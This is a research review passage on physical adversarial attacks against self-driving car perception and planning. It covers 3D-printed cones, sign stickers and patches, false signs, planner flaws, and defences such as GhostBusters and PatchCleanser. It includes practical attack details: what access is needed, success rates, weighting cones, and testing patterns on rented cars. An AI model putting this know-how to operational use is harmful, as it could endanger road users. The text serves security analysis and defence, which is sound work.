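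The gradient method hid the cone in all of the test scenes. Random dents of about the same size hid it in 8% of them, and a genetic algorithm hid it in 9% after 2,000 attempts per scene. Tu and colleagues had found little difference between a genetic algorithm and gradients, perhaps because they attacked only one network and let the shape change by far more than 2 cm.

The gradient method needs white-box access to both networks, and camera and LiDAR recordings of the road where the attacker plans to put the cone. Like Eykholt and colleagues, the team suggests that an attacker could reverse engineer a vehicle's software, and cites researchers who did this with Tesla's Autopilot. The team didn't need to do this because it attacked networks from Apollo and Autoware, which are both open-source driving systems.

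#### What the team built and what it simulated

| Setting | Object | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded road scenes | Simulated cone, bench and toy car | Camera and LiDAR | Both networks missed the cone and bench in every scene and the toy car in 91% to 97% |
| Real road | 75 cm cube, printed at full size | LiDAR | The network detected it in 1 of 108 frames, and a plain box in 84 of 99 |
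| Laboratory | Cone printed at 1:6.67 scale, about 15 cm high | Camera and LiDAR | The attack succeeded at 18 of 20 positions; the system detected a normal cone at 19 |
| Driving simulator | Simulated full-size cone | Camera and LiDAR | The car hit it in all 100 runs and never hit a normal cone |

The full-size result is good evidence that a printed shape can defeat a real LiDAR, though the test used an older Apollo network. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so the paper has no camera results for the cube. They tested the cone in miniature because a full-size one would have needed an industrial 3D printer, which a university laboratory couldn't afford. They don't state a price for either object.

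The laboratory test, which had a 90% success rate, placed the cone at the full-scale equivalent of only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. According to the paper, a car at 25 mph needs 7 metres to brake, so it would have to detect the cone from further away than the team tested with real equipment. The evidence for longer distances comes from simulated cones in recorded scenes, where the average success rate was over 95% from 5 to 35 metres.

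An attacker can make the cone easier to print by accepting a lower success rate. Without smoothing, 88.7% of the faces in the mesh cut through other faces, which requires a more precise and expensive printer. Smoothing reduced the share to 14.4% without lowering the success rate. Simplifying the mesh as well reduced it to 0.5%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 92%.

Running over a light plastic cone might do very little damage, so Cao and colleagues suggest weighting it, which could bring it to more than 100 kg. The attacker then needs help to move it, and probably a van. They also have to leave it in the middle of a lane, where human drivers will steer round it and somebody may drag it aside before the intended victim arrives.

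People may not find the altered cone's shape suspicious, but the evidence is limited. In an online survey of 105 drivers, about 60% accepted it as a valid traffic cone, and about the same share accepted a normal one. Since about 40% rejected even the normal cone, probably because the computer-generated images looked odd, the survey was not a very sensitive test.

### Ordinary objects in the right place

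An attacker can also take an ordinary object and compute where to put it, rather than computing a shape to build. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2021 with a board that a drone held in the air, so they had to fabricate almost nothing.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a version that keeps the objects on the ground and targets the car's prediction module. The researchers placed pieces of cardboard, shaped like road signs and billboards to look innocent, at positions they had computed near another vehicle. The extra laser points from the cardboard caused errors in detecting the vehicle and then in predicting its path. The researchers also tested the boards 0.3 metres away from the planned positions. An attacker could avoid most of that error by using a tape measure.

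*OBJVanish* (2025) also suggests that the arrangement of objects can matter more than the details of any one of them. In the CARLA driving simulator, changing the properties of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors, but combining several objects had a stronger effect on most detectors. The paper also describes a system that generates 3D objects from written descriptions and combines them with a human figure so that the detectors miss the person. If such generators become good enough, an attacker may no longer need to know how to make a 3D model.

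The right material can also replace a computed shape. Futurism reports that researchers covered a traffic cone with mirrors to hide it from the LiDAR of cars running Autoware. The mirrors sent the laser pulses towards the ground or the sky, so the sensor received no reflection from the cone. The researchers needed some trial and error to get the angles right.

#### A box beside an empty road

All the objects so far cause a sensor or network to make a mistake. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for flaws in the planning software and found that an attacker can stop a self-driving car even when it detects everything correctly. According to Shen and colleagues, none of the attack research published up to 2021 had studied this part of the system.

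One flaw was that Apollo's check for whether a lane is clear applies a safety margin even to obstacles outside the lane. The program starts with the edges of the lane and moves each edge inwards where needed to stay 0.4 metres from any obstacle. If the remaining gap is narrower than the car, which Apollo takes to be 2.11 metres wide, the program treats the lane as blocked. In a lane 2.8 metres wide with a box just beyond each edge, it would calculate a gap of 2 metres and stop the car, although the lane is empty and almost 0.7 metres wider than the car.

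Wan and colleagues found nine such flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulations and tests with recorded sensor data, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles completely off the road kept a car waiting on an empty road or at an empty junction.

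An attacker needs only a few boxes to exploit a flaw like this, but finding the flaw takes more work. The team wrote a program that generated thousands of traffic scenes and measured how close the planner's internal decisions came to an unnecessary stop. This requires the planner's source code, so the discovery was white-box even though the attack isn't. Once somebody publishes a flaw, later attackers don't have to find it themselves. Someone without the code could instead leave boxes by the road and watch how self-driving cars react, which would be slow but would attract little attention.

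These flaws are also easier to fix than a neural network's mistakes, because the planners follow rules that programmers wrote. A developer can change the margin rule so that the attacker's boxes no longer work, though the car might then pass too close to a real obstacle.

### When is the extra cost worth paying?

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign gains little from a solid replica. Cars approach a sign from roughly the same direction and read it with a camera, which a flat sticker can also affect. Even Cao and colleagues made little use of a 3D object's ability to attack from all sides. Their search turned the cone by no more than five degrees in either direction, and they don't report what happens if the wind or a passer-by turns it further. An attack that works from all sides is more useful on something that moves and turns, such as a vehicle or a handheld object.

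A computed shape makes the most sense for an attacker who wants a car with both camera and LiDAR to hit an obstacle it would normally avoid. A sticker can't do that because it leaves the LiDAR point cloud unchanged, and a mirrored cone may still be visible to the camera. The attacker needs access to both networks, a large printer and a way to transport the object. If someone removes the object, replacing it costs more than replacing a sticker.

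An attacker would also risk the object not working, because neither Tu's team nor Cao's tested its object on a commercial vehicle. That gap in testing doesn't seem to have closed since. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, published between 2019 and 2025, and found that real-world testing was still limited and that few studies attacked several sensors together.

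An attacker who only wants to stop a self-driving car has much cheaper options, and the evidence for these includes commercial vehicles. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which traffic cones that weren't blocking the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes, though they couldn't confirm the cause. Futurism reports that activists disabled Waymo's robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. The activists didn't need to alter the cone, but they had to walk up to a car covered in cameras.

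## What happens when the attacker does not know the model?

Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed full knowledge of the target network, and only about five assumed none. In some of those, the attacker computed a pattern on their own model and relied on it to fool the target too, while the rest used methods that needed no model. Nearly all the attacks that assumed partial or no knowledge dated from the last two years the survey covered, so researchers seem to have been moving towards more realistic conditions.

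These percentages reflect what researchers assumed the attacker knows, which may be more than an attacker needs to know. Researchers who want to show that networks have a weakness will naturally choose a network they can inspect. Some patterns computed on such a network also work on others, as the projected patterns that fooled Google Vision did.

In their newer survey, Khan, Islam and Hasan found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar relied on white-box assumptions. They infer that attacks which change physical objects are more accessible than attacks which interfere with a sensor directly, for example with a laser. They may be right, since paper and cardboard are cheap, but they did not compare the 48 studies on cost, which depends on more than how much the attacker must know. Their seven dimensions included the sensor, the attacker's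 knowledge and the test environment.

### What can replace the missing knowledge?

An attacker who does not know the model usually designs the attack on a surrogate, another model they do have access to, which can be free. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed patterns against the sign recognition in commercially available cars. For stop signs, they downloaded two detectors that others had already trained. For American speed-limit signs, they had to train their own on a public collection of sign photographs, which takes more skill but no access to a carmaker.

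Attackers also need little computing time. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed three methods on a single data-centre graphics card and found that they took 27 to 63 minutes per pattern.

Getting the method to work may take longer. None of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues chose had public code, so they rebuilt all three from the papers and consulted the original authors, who might be less willing to help a stranger without a university address. AI coding assistants could reduce this work. They wrote all the code for the licence-plate frame, but that project had no comparison group working without them, so we don't know how much skill they replaced.

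An attacker also can't learn from a surrogate whether the pattern will transfer to the target model. Ma and colleagues tested a false stop sign made with SIB, a method from 2019, in 1,000 simulated scenes. The sign fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time. Against seven other detectors, its success rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%.

An attacker who doesn't know the model can also query the target repeatedly, adjusting the pattern after each result. This is practical with an online service, and Burbano and colleagues used it to optimise their printed commands. Querying a car is much slower because every attempt requires a new print and another drive. The car's display also either shows a sign or doesn't, so the attacker has no confidence score to tell whether a small change helped.

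Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each, or about three minutes per drive. Cao and colleagues allowed their genetic algorithm up to 2,000 attempts per scene. At three minutes each, 2,000 attempts would take roughly 100 hours, not counting the printing. Showing the patterns on a screen in front of a parked car would be faster, but the attacker would have to check that they also worked in print.

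Testing a few finished patterns costs much less than searching for one this way. Twelve of the 14 signs carried attack patterns, and the team borrowed or rented its cars. An attacker who knows what car the victim drives could in principle borrow or rent the same model and test which patterns work on it before using them. An attacker who wants to affect any passing car would have to test many car models.

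An attacker can also choose a target whose software is public, which gives full white-box knowledge for free. Researchers attacked Apollo, Autoware and the open-source plate reader this way, but it only helps if the victim uses that software. Eykholt et al. and Cao et al. suggested that attackers could reverse engineer a closed system, but Wang et al. say there is no effective way to do this for commercial sign readers in general. Experts might still manage it for one product, but none of these papers estimates the cost.

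Plain pictures need no substitute, but people can recognise them too, and they are little use for hiding a sign.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran the largest published test so far of whether printed patterns transfer to cars sold to the public. They tested hiding attacks, using the three methods that had already shown some transfer with real prints: RP2 (the method behind the black and white stickers), SIB and FTE (2022). They computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

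The four cars came from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The paper lists five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, by agreement with the manufacturers, doesn't identify which four the team tested. One car (C1) reads stop signs, two (C3 and C4) read speed limits, and one (C2) reads both. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three methods and two surrogates, made 30 combinations. The team drove past the sign three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

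| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Computed on YOLOv5 | Computed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 pairings | 1 of 5 pairings |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 pairings | 0 of 5 pairings |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 pairings | 0 of 5 pairings |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from C2 on all three drives. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The cars read ordinary signs correctly on every drive.

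Published transfer rates would have been a poor guide for an attacker choosing between these methods. RP2 had the lowest published rate but produced one of the two successes. FTE had the highest, and its paper reported fooling a commercial car, but the attack failed on all four of these cars. When the team repeated the original experiments on academic networks, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so mistakes in rebuilding them probably don't explain the failures.

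The university's press release (UC Irvine, 2025) stressed the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks. Stickers are cheap, but an attacker who picked one of these 30 combinations at random would have a one in 15 chance of success.

The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is partly due to how the attacks were measured. The older papers generally counted single frames on academic networks, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives, in which one clear reading at the wrong moment could spoil the attack.

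Three drives per combination is also very few. A pattern that worked half the time would still fail on all three drives one time in eight. The team argues that more attempts would probably not have changed the results, since each drive already gave the car many chances to read the sign. It also says that 30 attempts per sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed completely.

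All the drives took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, so the results don't show what happens at dusk or at normal speed. They also cover only what the car displayed.

The team estimates that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" seems too strong, because the team added up the sales of all five brands on its list, including the one it didn't test, and assumed that all cars from the same brand behave alike.

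### Cars that remember signs

One reason for the failures may be that some cars keep signs in memory. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then it drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory every time, but C1 never did.

This is spatial memorisation. These cars keep a detected sign until they pass its position, however long that takes, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. The design makes sense because a stop sign matters until the car reaches it, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. All three cars that read speed limits showed the new limit only as they passed the sign.

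A hiding attack therefore fails if the car detects the sign even once. An appearing attack needs only one false detection, because the car stores it.

Suppose the car has $n$ separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$. If the moments were independent, the success rates for the whole approach would be

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^{n} .$$

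| Success at each moment, $p$ | Moments, $n$ | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | almost 100% |

To succeed on half of all approaches with ten moments each, a hiding attack needs a 93% chance of working at each moment, while an appearing attack can do so with a chance of less than 7%.

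Real camera frames are not independent. Two frames taken a moment apart look almost the same, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If every frame gave the same result, both attacks would succeed at rate $p$. The true figures presumably lie between $p$ and the values the formulas give, which exaggerate the gap between the two attacks but correctly show which one succeeds more often.

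Wang and colleagues use a more general version in which the success rate changes with distance. They divide the approach into $k$ stretches of equal length, with success rate $f_i$ in stretch $i$, and calculate

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,n/k}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-f_i)^{n/k}, \qquad n = \frac{d}{v\,t} .$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the car can normally detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a detection. Suppose a pattern never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it will never hide a sign and will always make one appear.

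The formula also suggests that the slow speed in the car park made hiding harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. With one detection moment per second and $p = 0.9$, a hiding attack would succeed on about 9% of slow approaches and 68% of fast ones. Some patterns that failed in the test might therefore do better on a real road.

Memorisation can't explain all the failures, though. C1 resisted all six patterns without memorising signs, and the only car the patterns fooled, C2, does memorise them. The two successful patterns must have worked almost continuously to hide a sign from C2 throughout three slow approaches. The match between the pattern and the car's network seems to have mattered at least as much as the car's memory of signs.

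### Does a patch need full knowledge of the model?

Computed patterns don't always need white-box access, although Nassi and colleagues imply that they do by counting freedom from it among the advantages of phantoms. The two patterns that succeeded on C2 came from public detectors, and the team never inspected the car's own model. The patterned umbrellas that attracted commercial drones didn't need white-box access either.

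Full knowledge of the model doesn't guarantee success either. Wang and colleagues printed stop-sign patterns and recorded them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They measured the per-frame rate on the network each pattern was designed for and the average rate on six other networks, then used the formula to estimate the success rate against a car that memorises signs.

| Method | White-box, per frame | White-box, with memorisation | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, with memorisation |
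|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that memorises signs would detect and store the sign. FTE was weakest between 15 and 20 metres, at 3.1%. An attacker with full knowledge would need to fix those weak ranges, which the average rate does not show.

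Oddly, RP2 and FTE do better in the last column, where the attacker does not know the model, than in the white-box column. This probably comes from averaging over six networks. A pattern that always fooled one network and never fooled the other five would score 17%. Roughly the same thing happened with the real cars, where a pattern worked either every time or not at all.

The estimates with memorisation are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how quickly these cars store a sign. One second was enough in the tests, and the team didn't try anything shorter. The team averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph, so the number of detection moments ranges from about two to more than 50. If real cars need close to a second, hiding attacks are more dangerous than the table suggests.

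White-box access mainly makes the attack more predictable. The attacker can test the pattern on the network at home, find the distances at which it fails and keep improving it. SIB shows how much this can help, with an estimated 45.1% for white-box attacks against 12.4% for transfer. Without access, the attacker can get some of the same information by testing finished prints on the same model of car as the target. An attacker who can do neither can't tell beforehand whether the pattern will work on the target.

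### A computed sign that most people don't recognise

Appearing attacks should do much better under the same conditions, and one result fits this expectation. Ma and colleagues developed DiffSign, a method for making a picture that a car detects as a traffic sign but most people don't recognize as one. In November 2025, they reported a 97% success rate on two commercial cars. Their paper shares two authors with the study of four cars, so it is not fully independent evidence.

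DiffSign uses an image generator that turns random noise into a picture, guided by a written description. The text describes a sign with the feature people rely on most replaced, for example by a ghost instead of the word "STOP". The software then adjusts the noise and part of the text input until YOLOv5, the surrogate, detects a sign. A second network, which scores how well a picture matches a text, keeps the replacement in the picture.

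DiffSign's pictures can resemble street art or a logo. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the DiffSign picture for a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. Only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find it strange.

Its 97% should not be set directly against 6.67%, because the two tests measured different things:

| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
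|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a real sign | Make a false sign appear |
| Cars | Four | Two |
| Signs | Stop, 25 mph limit | 5 km/h limit, children crossing |
| Drives | Three per combination | Ten per scenario |
| What the attack must do | Prevent every lasting detection | Cause one detection |
| Success rate | 6.67% | 97% |

Ma and colleagues allowed for memorisation by driving each car away after every pass until the sign was no longer in its memory. They tested on a sunny afternoon, with the picture directly ahead or off to the side, and an observer in the back seat watched the displays. As in the hiding test, the result shows only what the car displayed, not whether it braked.

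Some of the success probably comes from better transfer. The team tested the printed false stop sign on a sunny day against six detectors it hadn't used in the search. The sign fooled them in 90% of frames on average, with a low of 64% on YOLOv4. In the simulated scenes where SIB failed on almost every detector except its own surrogate, DiffSign averaged 82.7% across eight detectors.

This is probably because DiffSign keeps much of what makes a sign look like a sign. When the team removed only the text from its stop signs, detectors still found a sign 82% of the time. Removing the colour lowered this to 69%, and removing the shape lowered it to 62%. People depended more on the text, and only 19% recognised a stop sign without it. DiffSign is therefore between a plain picture and a computed pattern, and may transfer well for the same reason that phantoms do. The Mobileye device in the phantom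 tests also accepted false colours, though it rejected every wrong outline.

An ordinary printed sign would be the most useful comparison for judging cost. The four cars in the hiding test read ordinary signs on all 15 drives, so a plain false sign would probably have done at least as well as DiffSign. The extra work gives the attacker a picture that drivers and police are less likely to recognise as a sign. That could matter a lot for something that has to stay up for weeks, but very little for a projection that lasts half a second.

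The extra work may also shrink, because Ma and colleagues say they will publish their code and all the pictures they generated. Anyone could then print a picture that has already worked on two commercial cars, but would still have to find out whether it works on others.

### One detection has to come in time

Memorisation makes simple attacks that create false signs more attractive. Wang and colleagues estimate that, through transfer, SIB's false stop sign would succeed 64.2% of the time and its hiding pattern 12.4%. They also checked a design that other researchers had introduced to make false signs work at more distances. It raised RP2's average per-frame success rate from under 70% to over 80%, but the estimated rate with memorisation was already 98.2% without the design, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from the more complicated pattern.

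Under the formula, one detection at any distance is enough, which is reasonable for a sign on a display but not for braking. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues placed false stop signs from several methods in front of a self-driving car, ten times each. The car stopped every time for DiffSign and never for the others. The team attributes this to detection distance. The car detected DiffSign's sign from much further away than SIB's, which it detected only at short range, too late to affect its driving. SIB's estimated rates may therefore be a poor guide to whether a car would stop.

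Memorisation could reduce the time and exposure that a phantom attack requires. If a car stores a projected sign as it stores a real one, the attacker can switch the projector off after a second, well before the car arrives. Nobody has published a test of this with a projection. The memory experiment used signs that the team held up and took away, and it doesn't show whether the half-second that stopped a Tesla would be long enough for these cars.

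A car's ability to remember signs does not help an attacker who uses a printed or projected pattern to hide one. In the moving-car test by Lovisotto and colleagues, the projected pattern made two detectors miss the stop sign in over 77% of frames. However, a car that remembers signs might need only one second of correct detection among the remaining frames to store the sign and display it until the junction.

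Attacks that turn one sign into another, as RP2 originally did, are harder to judge. If a car keeps its first reading of a sign, the pattern has to work from far away, where the sign is small in the image. If later readings replace earlier ones, a speed-limit pattern has to work just before the car passes. Wang and colleagues didn't test which rule these cars follow, so an attacker would have to find out for each car model.

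## How do extra sensors and authenticity checks change the cost?

Most of the attacks that worked on commercial products only had to fool a camera. Many cars also have radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and some have LiDAR. Sensor fusion combines readings from these sensors before the car decides what is in front of it, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one. Carmakers can also add software that checks whether a detected sign is a projection, or whether part of an image is a patch.

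How much fusion adds to the attacker's costs depends on what each sensor receives:

| Attack | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom pedestrian on the road | A person | The flat road | No echo from a person |
| Patch that hides a car | No car | The car's usual shape | The car's usual echo |
| Patch that hides a stop sign | No stop sign | A flat plate on a pole | Nothing about what the sign means |
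| Object shaped for camera and LiDAR | Nothing the network detects | Nothing the network detects | Depends on the material |

A phantom pedestrian should be the easiest to expose because it has no depth. A patch that hides a car has a similar weakness, since LiDAR and radar can still detect the car.

Combining sensors does little to protect sign reading from printed fakes, because only the camera can read a sign's words and colours. LiDAR could in principle expose a stop sign projected onto a wall, since it would detect no separate plate, but a false sign printed on a board has the right shape.

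Cao and colleagues showed that a solid object, in their case a traffic cone, can deceive camera and LiDAR together, but the attacker then needs to know both sensors' networks. Deceiving radar as well may not add much to the cost of materials. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe objects wrapped in metal foil that deceived radar, and in one study the camera and LiDAR too. Foil is cheap, so most of the extra cost is probably in the design.

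### When the readings conflict

In late fusion, the software detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches the results. Khan, Islam and Hasan give a typical test for a match:

$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(b_L),\, b_C\big) > \tau .$$

$b_L$ is a box from the LiDAR data, $\mathrm{Proj}$ converts it to an outline in the camera image, $b_C$ is the camera's box, and $\tau$ is the required overlap. (Early fusion combines the data first and runs one detector on the result.) An attack on a single sensor leaves either a box without a match or a real object with only one box, and the designers have to decide what the car does in that case.

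Suppose that, without any attack, the camera misses 2% of real obstacles, the LiDAR misses 5%, and each reports a false obstacle 1% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms | Sensors to fool for an appearing attack | Sensors to fool for a hiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 0.1% | 2.0% | One | Both |
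| Brake only if both do | 6.9% | 0.01% | Both | One |

Neither rule makes it harder both to create phantom obstacles and to hide real ones. If a carmaker tries to stop phantoms by requiring a second sensor to confirm each obstacle, real obstacles become easier to hide, and its cars will miss more of them even when nobody is attacking.

Carmakers have good reason to prefer the first rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the obstacle is real, $C_{\text{hit}}$ the harm from hitting it and $C_{\text{brake}}$ the harm from braking for nothing. Braking causes less expected harm when

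$$p > \frac{C_{\text{brake}}}{C_{\text{brake}} + C_{\text{hit}}} .$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is there is above about 1%. A missing radar echo could greatly reduce that probability and still leave it above 1%. The threshold is higher if a lorry is following closely at motorway speed, since an unnecessary stop could then be almost as harmful as hitting a pedestrian.

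This may be why the Tesla tested in 2020 braked for a projected pedestrian although it had radar and ultrasonic sensors. Nassi and colleagues believe the car probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating a visual detection as real even when its other sensors detect nothing. They had no access to Tesla's software, so they couldn't rule out that it didn't use radar for pedestrians at all. Either way, the radar added nothing to the cost of the attack. The car slowed only slightly, possibly because the software discarded the detection after a few more readings, but the test doesn't show this.

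Researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence without testing it. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that 16 of the 48 studies they examined proposed defences designed for several sensors, often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack the study had demonstrated.

### The painted wall

The best-known public comparison of a camera-based car with a LiDAR car is Mark Rober's YouTube video "Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?", posted on March 14, 2025. Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla hit the wall at 40 mph, according to ZME Science. A Lexus that the sensor company Luminar had fitted with LiDAR stopped in time. Rober ran six tests, several with a child-sized dummy. The Car Guide's *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reports that the Tesla also failed in fog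 and heavy rain, and that the Lexus avoided a collision every time.

Tesla owners and fans objected to the method. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), on a Tesla enthusiast site, quotes a viewer who noticed that Autopilot was engaged at 39 mph in one shot but at 42 mph and much closer to the wall in the crash footage. This suggests that the video combined more than one run. The site also cited the Luminar branding throughout the video as a conflict of interest. Others complained that Rober had used Autopilot instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving software. One post quoted by Deltia's Gaming claimed that "nothing was on" when the car crashed.

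Rober answered the last point by posting raw footage. Sportskeeda (2025) quotes him as saying that Autopilot disengaged 17 frames before the wall, that he didn't know why, and that his feet weren't on the pedals. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames last just over half a second, and a car at 40 mph covers about ten metres in that time. It would need roughly 20 metres to stop under hard braking. So even if the disengagement explains why the car didn't brake at the very end, Autopilot had already failed to brake while there was room to stop.

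The objection about Full Self-Driving was stronger, but Kyle Paul partly answered it when he repeated the test a few days later. His Model Y had that software switched on and still failed. His newer Cybertruck did better, which suggests that a camera system can sometimes detect such a wall without LiDAR.

The conflict of interest matters more for the comparison between the cars than for the crash itself. Rober compared two cars with different software, one of them a LiDAR company's test vehicle, so the video can't show how much of the difference was due to the sensor. LiDAR probably helped, because a wall across the road is a large solid surface and paint doesn't change its shape.

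An extra sensor should stop a hiding attack like this one if the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something. The same car could still brake for a projected pedestrian, even if it passes this test. The attacker needs no model or special equipment for the wall, but it has to be as wide as the road, and human drivers may stop to investigate.

### Checking whether a sign is a projection

A carmaker can also look for signs of a phantom in the camera image itself. Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters for this purpose. It runs after the car's detector has found a road sign, and it consists of four small neural networks with different inputs:

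- The light network receives the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- The context network receives the area around the sign with the sign itself removed, and learns where signs usually stand.
- The surface network receives the cropped sign in colour, where bricks or leaves may show through.
- The depth network receives the apparent motion between video frames, which depends on how far away each part of the scene is.

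A fifth network combines the results of the other four and classifies the sign as real or projected. The researchers trained the system on dashcam footage of real signs at night and of signs they projected onto nine surfaces.

On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real signs. A single network trained for the same job caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to the seven sign detectors that the phantoms had fooled cut the attack's average success rate from about 90% to less than 1%. Checking each sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a graphics card, so the defence needs very little computing.

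The test found no false positives, but it was too small to show that there would be none on the road. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 100 signs a day could ignore a real one every two or three weeks. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so new streets and surfaces might be harder.

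To test the system against attackers who knew how it worked, the team then used eight white-box methods to compute images meant to fool both the sign detector and GhostBusters. The four networks together were more accurate than any one of them alone, by more than 50% on average. The researchers say this is because some of the clues are difficult to change together. For example, projecting onto a smooth wall avoids a visible brick texture, but a wall is still an odd place for a sign. The team doesn't report projecting these images onto a real surface, where they would also have to work despite the projector's colour errors.

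GhostBusters would remove a phantom's main advantage for the attacker, which is that a plain picture needs no model. The attacker would need a copy of the checking software or a surrogate for it, and a much better site. The simplest way around it may be to print a false sign on a board and fix it to a pole. That sign has an ordinary surface, normal brightness and a plausible position, so the system is unlikely to reject it. GhostBusters' training data contained projections but no digital billboards, so the tests don't show whether it would have caught the sign in the burger advertisement.

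### Covering up a patch

Defences against patches can use the fact that a small patch loses its effect when covered, while a network can often still recognise a real object that is partly hidden. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a certified defence based on this difference. For some images, it can prove that no patch up to a certain size could change the answer.

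The software first makes a set of plain square masks placed so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks spaced $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide. The software classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers match, it returns that answer.

If the answers under single masks disagree, the software tests each minority answer by adding every other mask in turn. It accepts a minority answer that stays the same under all of these second masks, and otherwise keeps the majority answer. Suppose the network reads the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. In the attacked image, the mask that covers the patch then gives the correct answer, and so does every pair that includes it. The software will reject a wrong minority answer, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct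 answer.

This guarantee is hard to get for traffic signs, as Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the number, and then 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With an ordinary training method, one of their networks couldn't certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. The team therefore trained networks on signs that already had pairs of masks over them, with extra masks near the centre. The results for the better network, on 2,000 images and with patches that covered 2.4% of each, were:

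| | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean signs, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Signs with a certified correct answer | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Patched signs, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Patched signs, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Saxena and colleagues put the loss of accuracy on clean signs at 2.4 percentage points, but that compares two defended networks. A carmaker starting from an undefended network would lose 5.5 points on clean signs, from 99.2% to 93.7%, and gain 9.1 points on patched ones. If all errors mattered equally, more than a third of signs would have to carry patches before the defence reduced the total number of errors. The real threshold is probably lower, because a car reads each sign several times and an attacker may choose the most dangerous error, but patched signs are presumably very rare.

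The defence also takes more computing. With 36 masks, the network processes each sign at least 36 times, and up to 666 times if the answers differ. The test used digital patches computed to fool the undefended network, so attackers who target the defence could succeed more often on the 40% of signs without a certificate.

The guarantee covers one small square patch, which excludes several attacks described earlier. The black and white stickers on the stop sign were in separate places. The ring patch runs round the whole edge of a sign, so a mask that covered it would hide the sign too. A projected pattern can cover the entire sign, which is also how it got past SentiNet. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a pattern outside the guarantee at little expense, although the pattern may still fail.

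#### Cheaper guarantees

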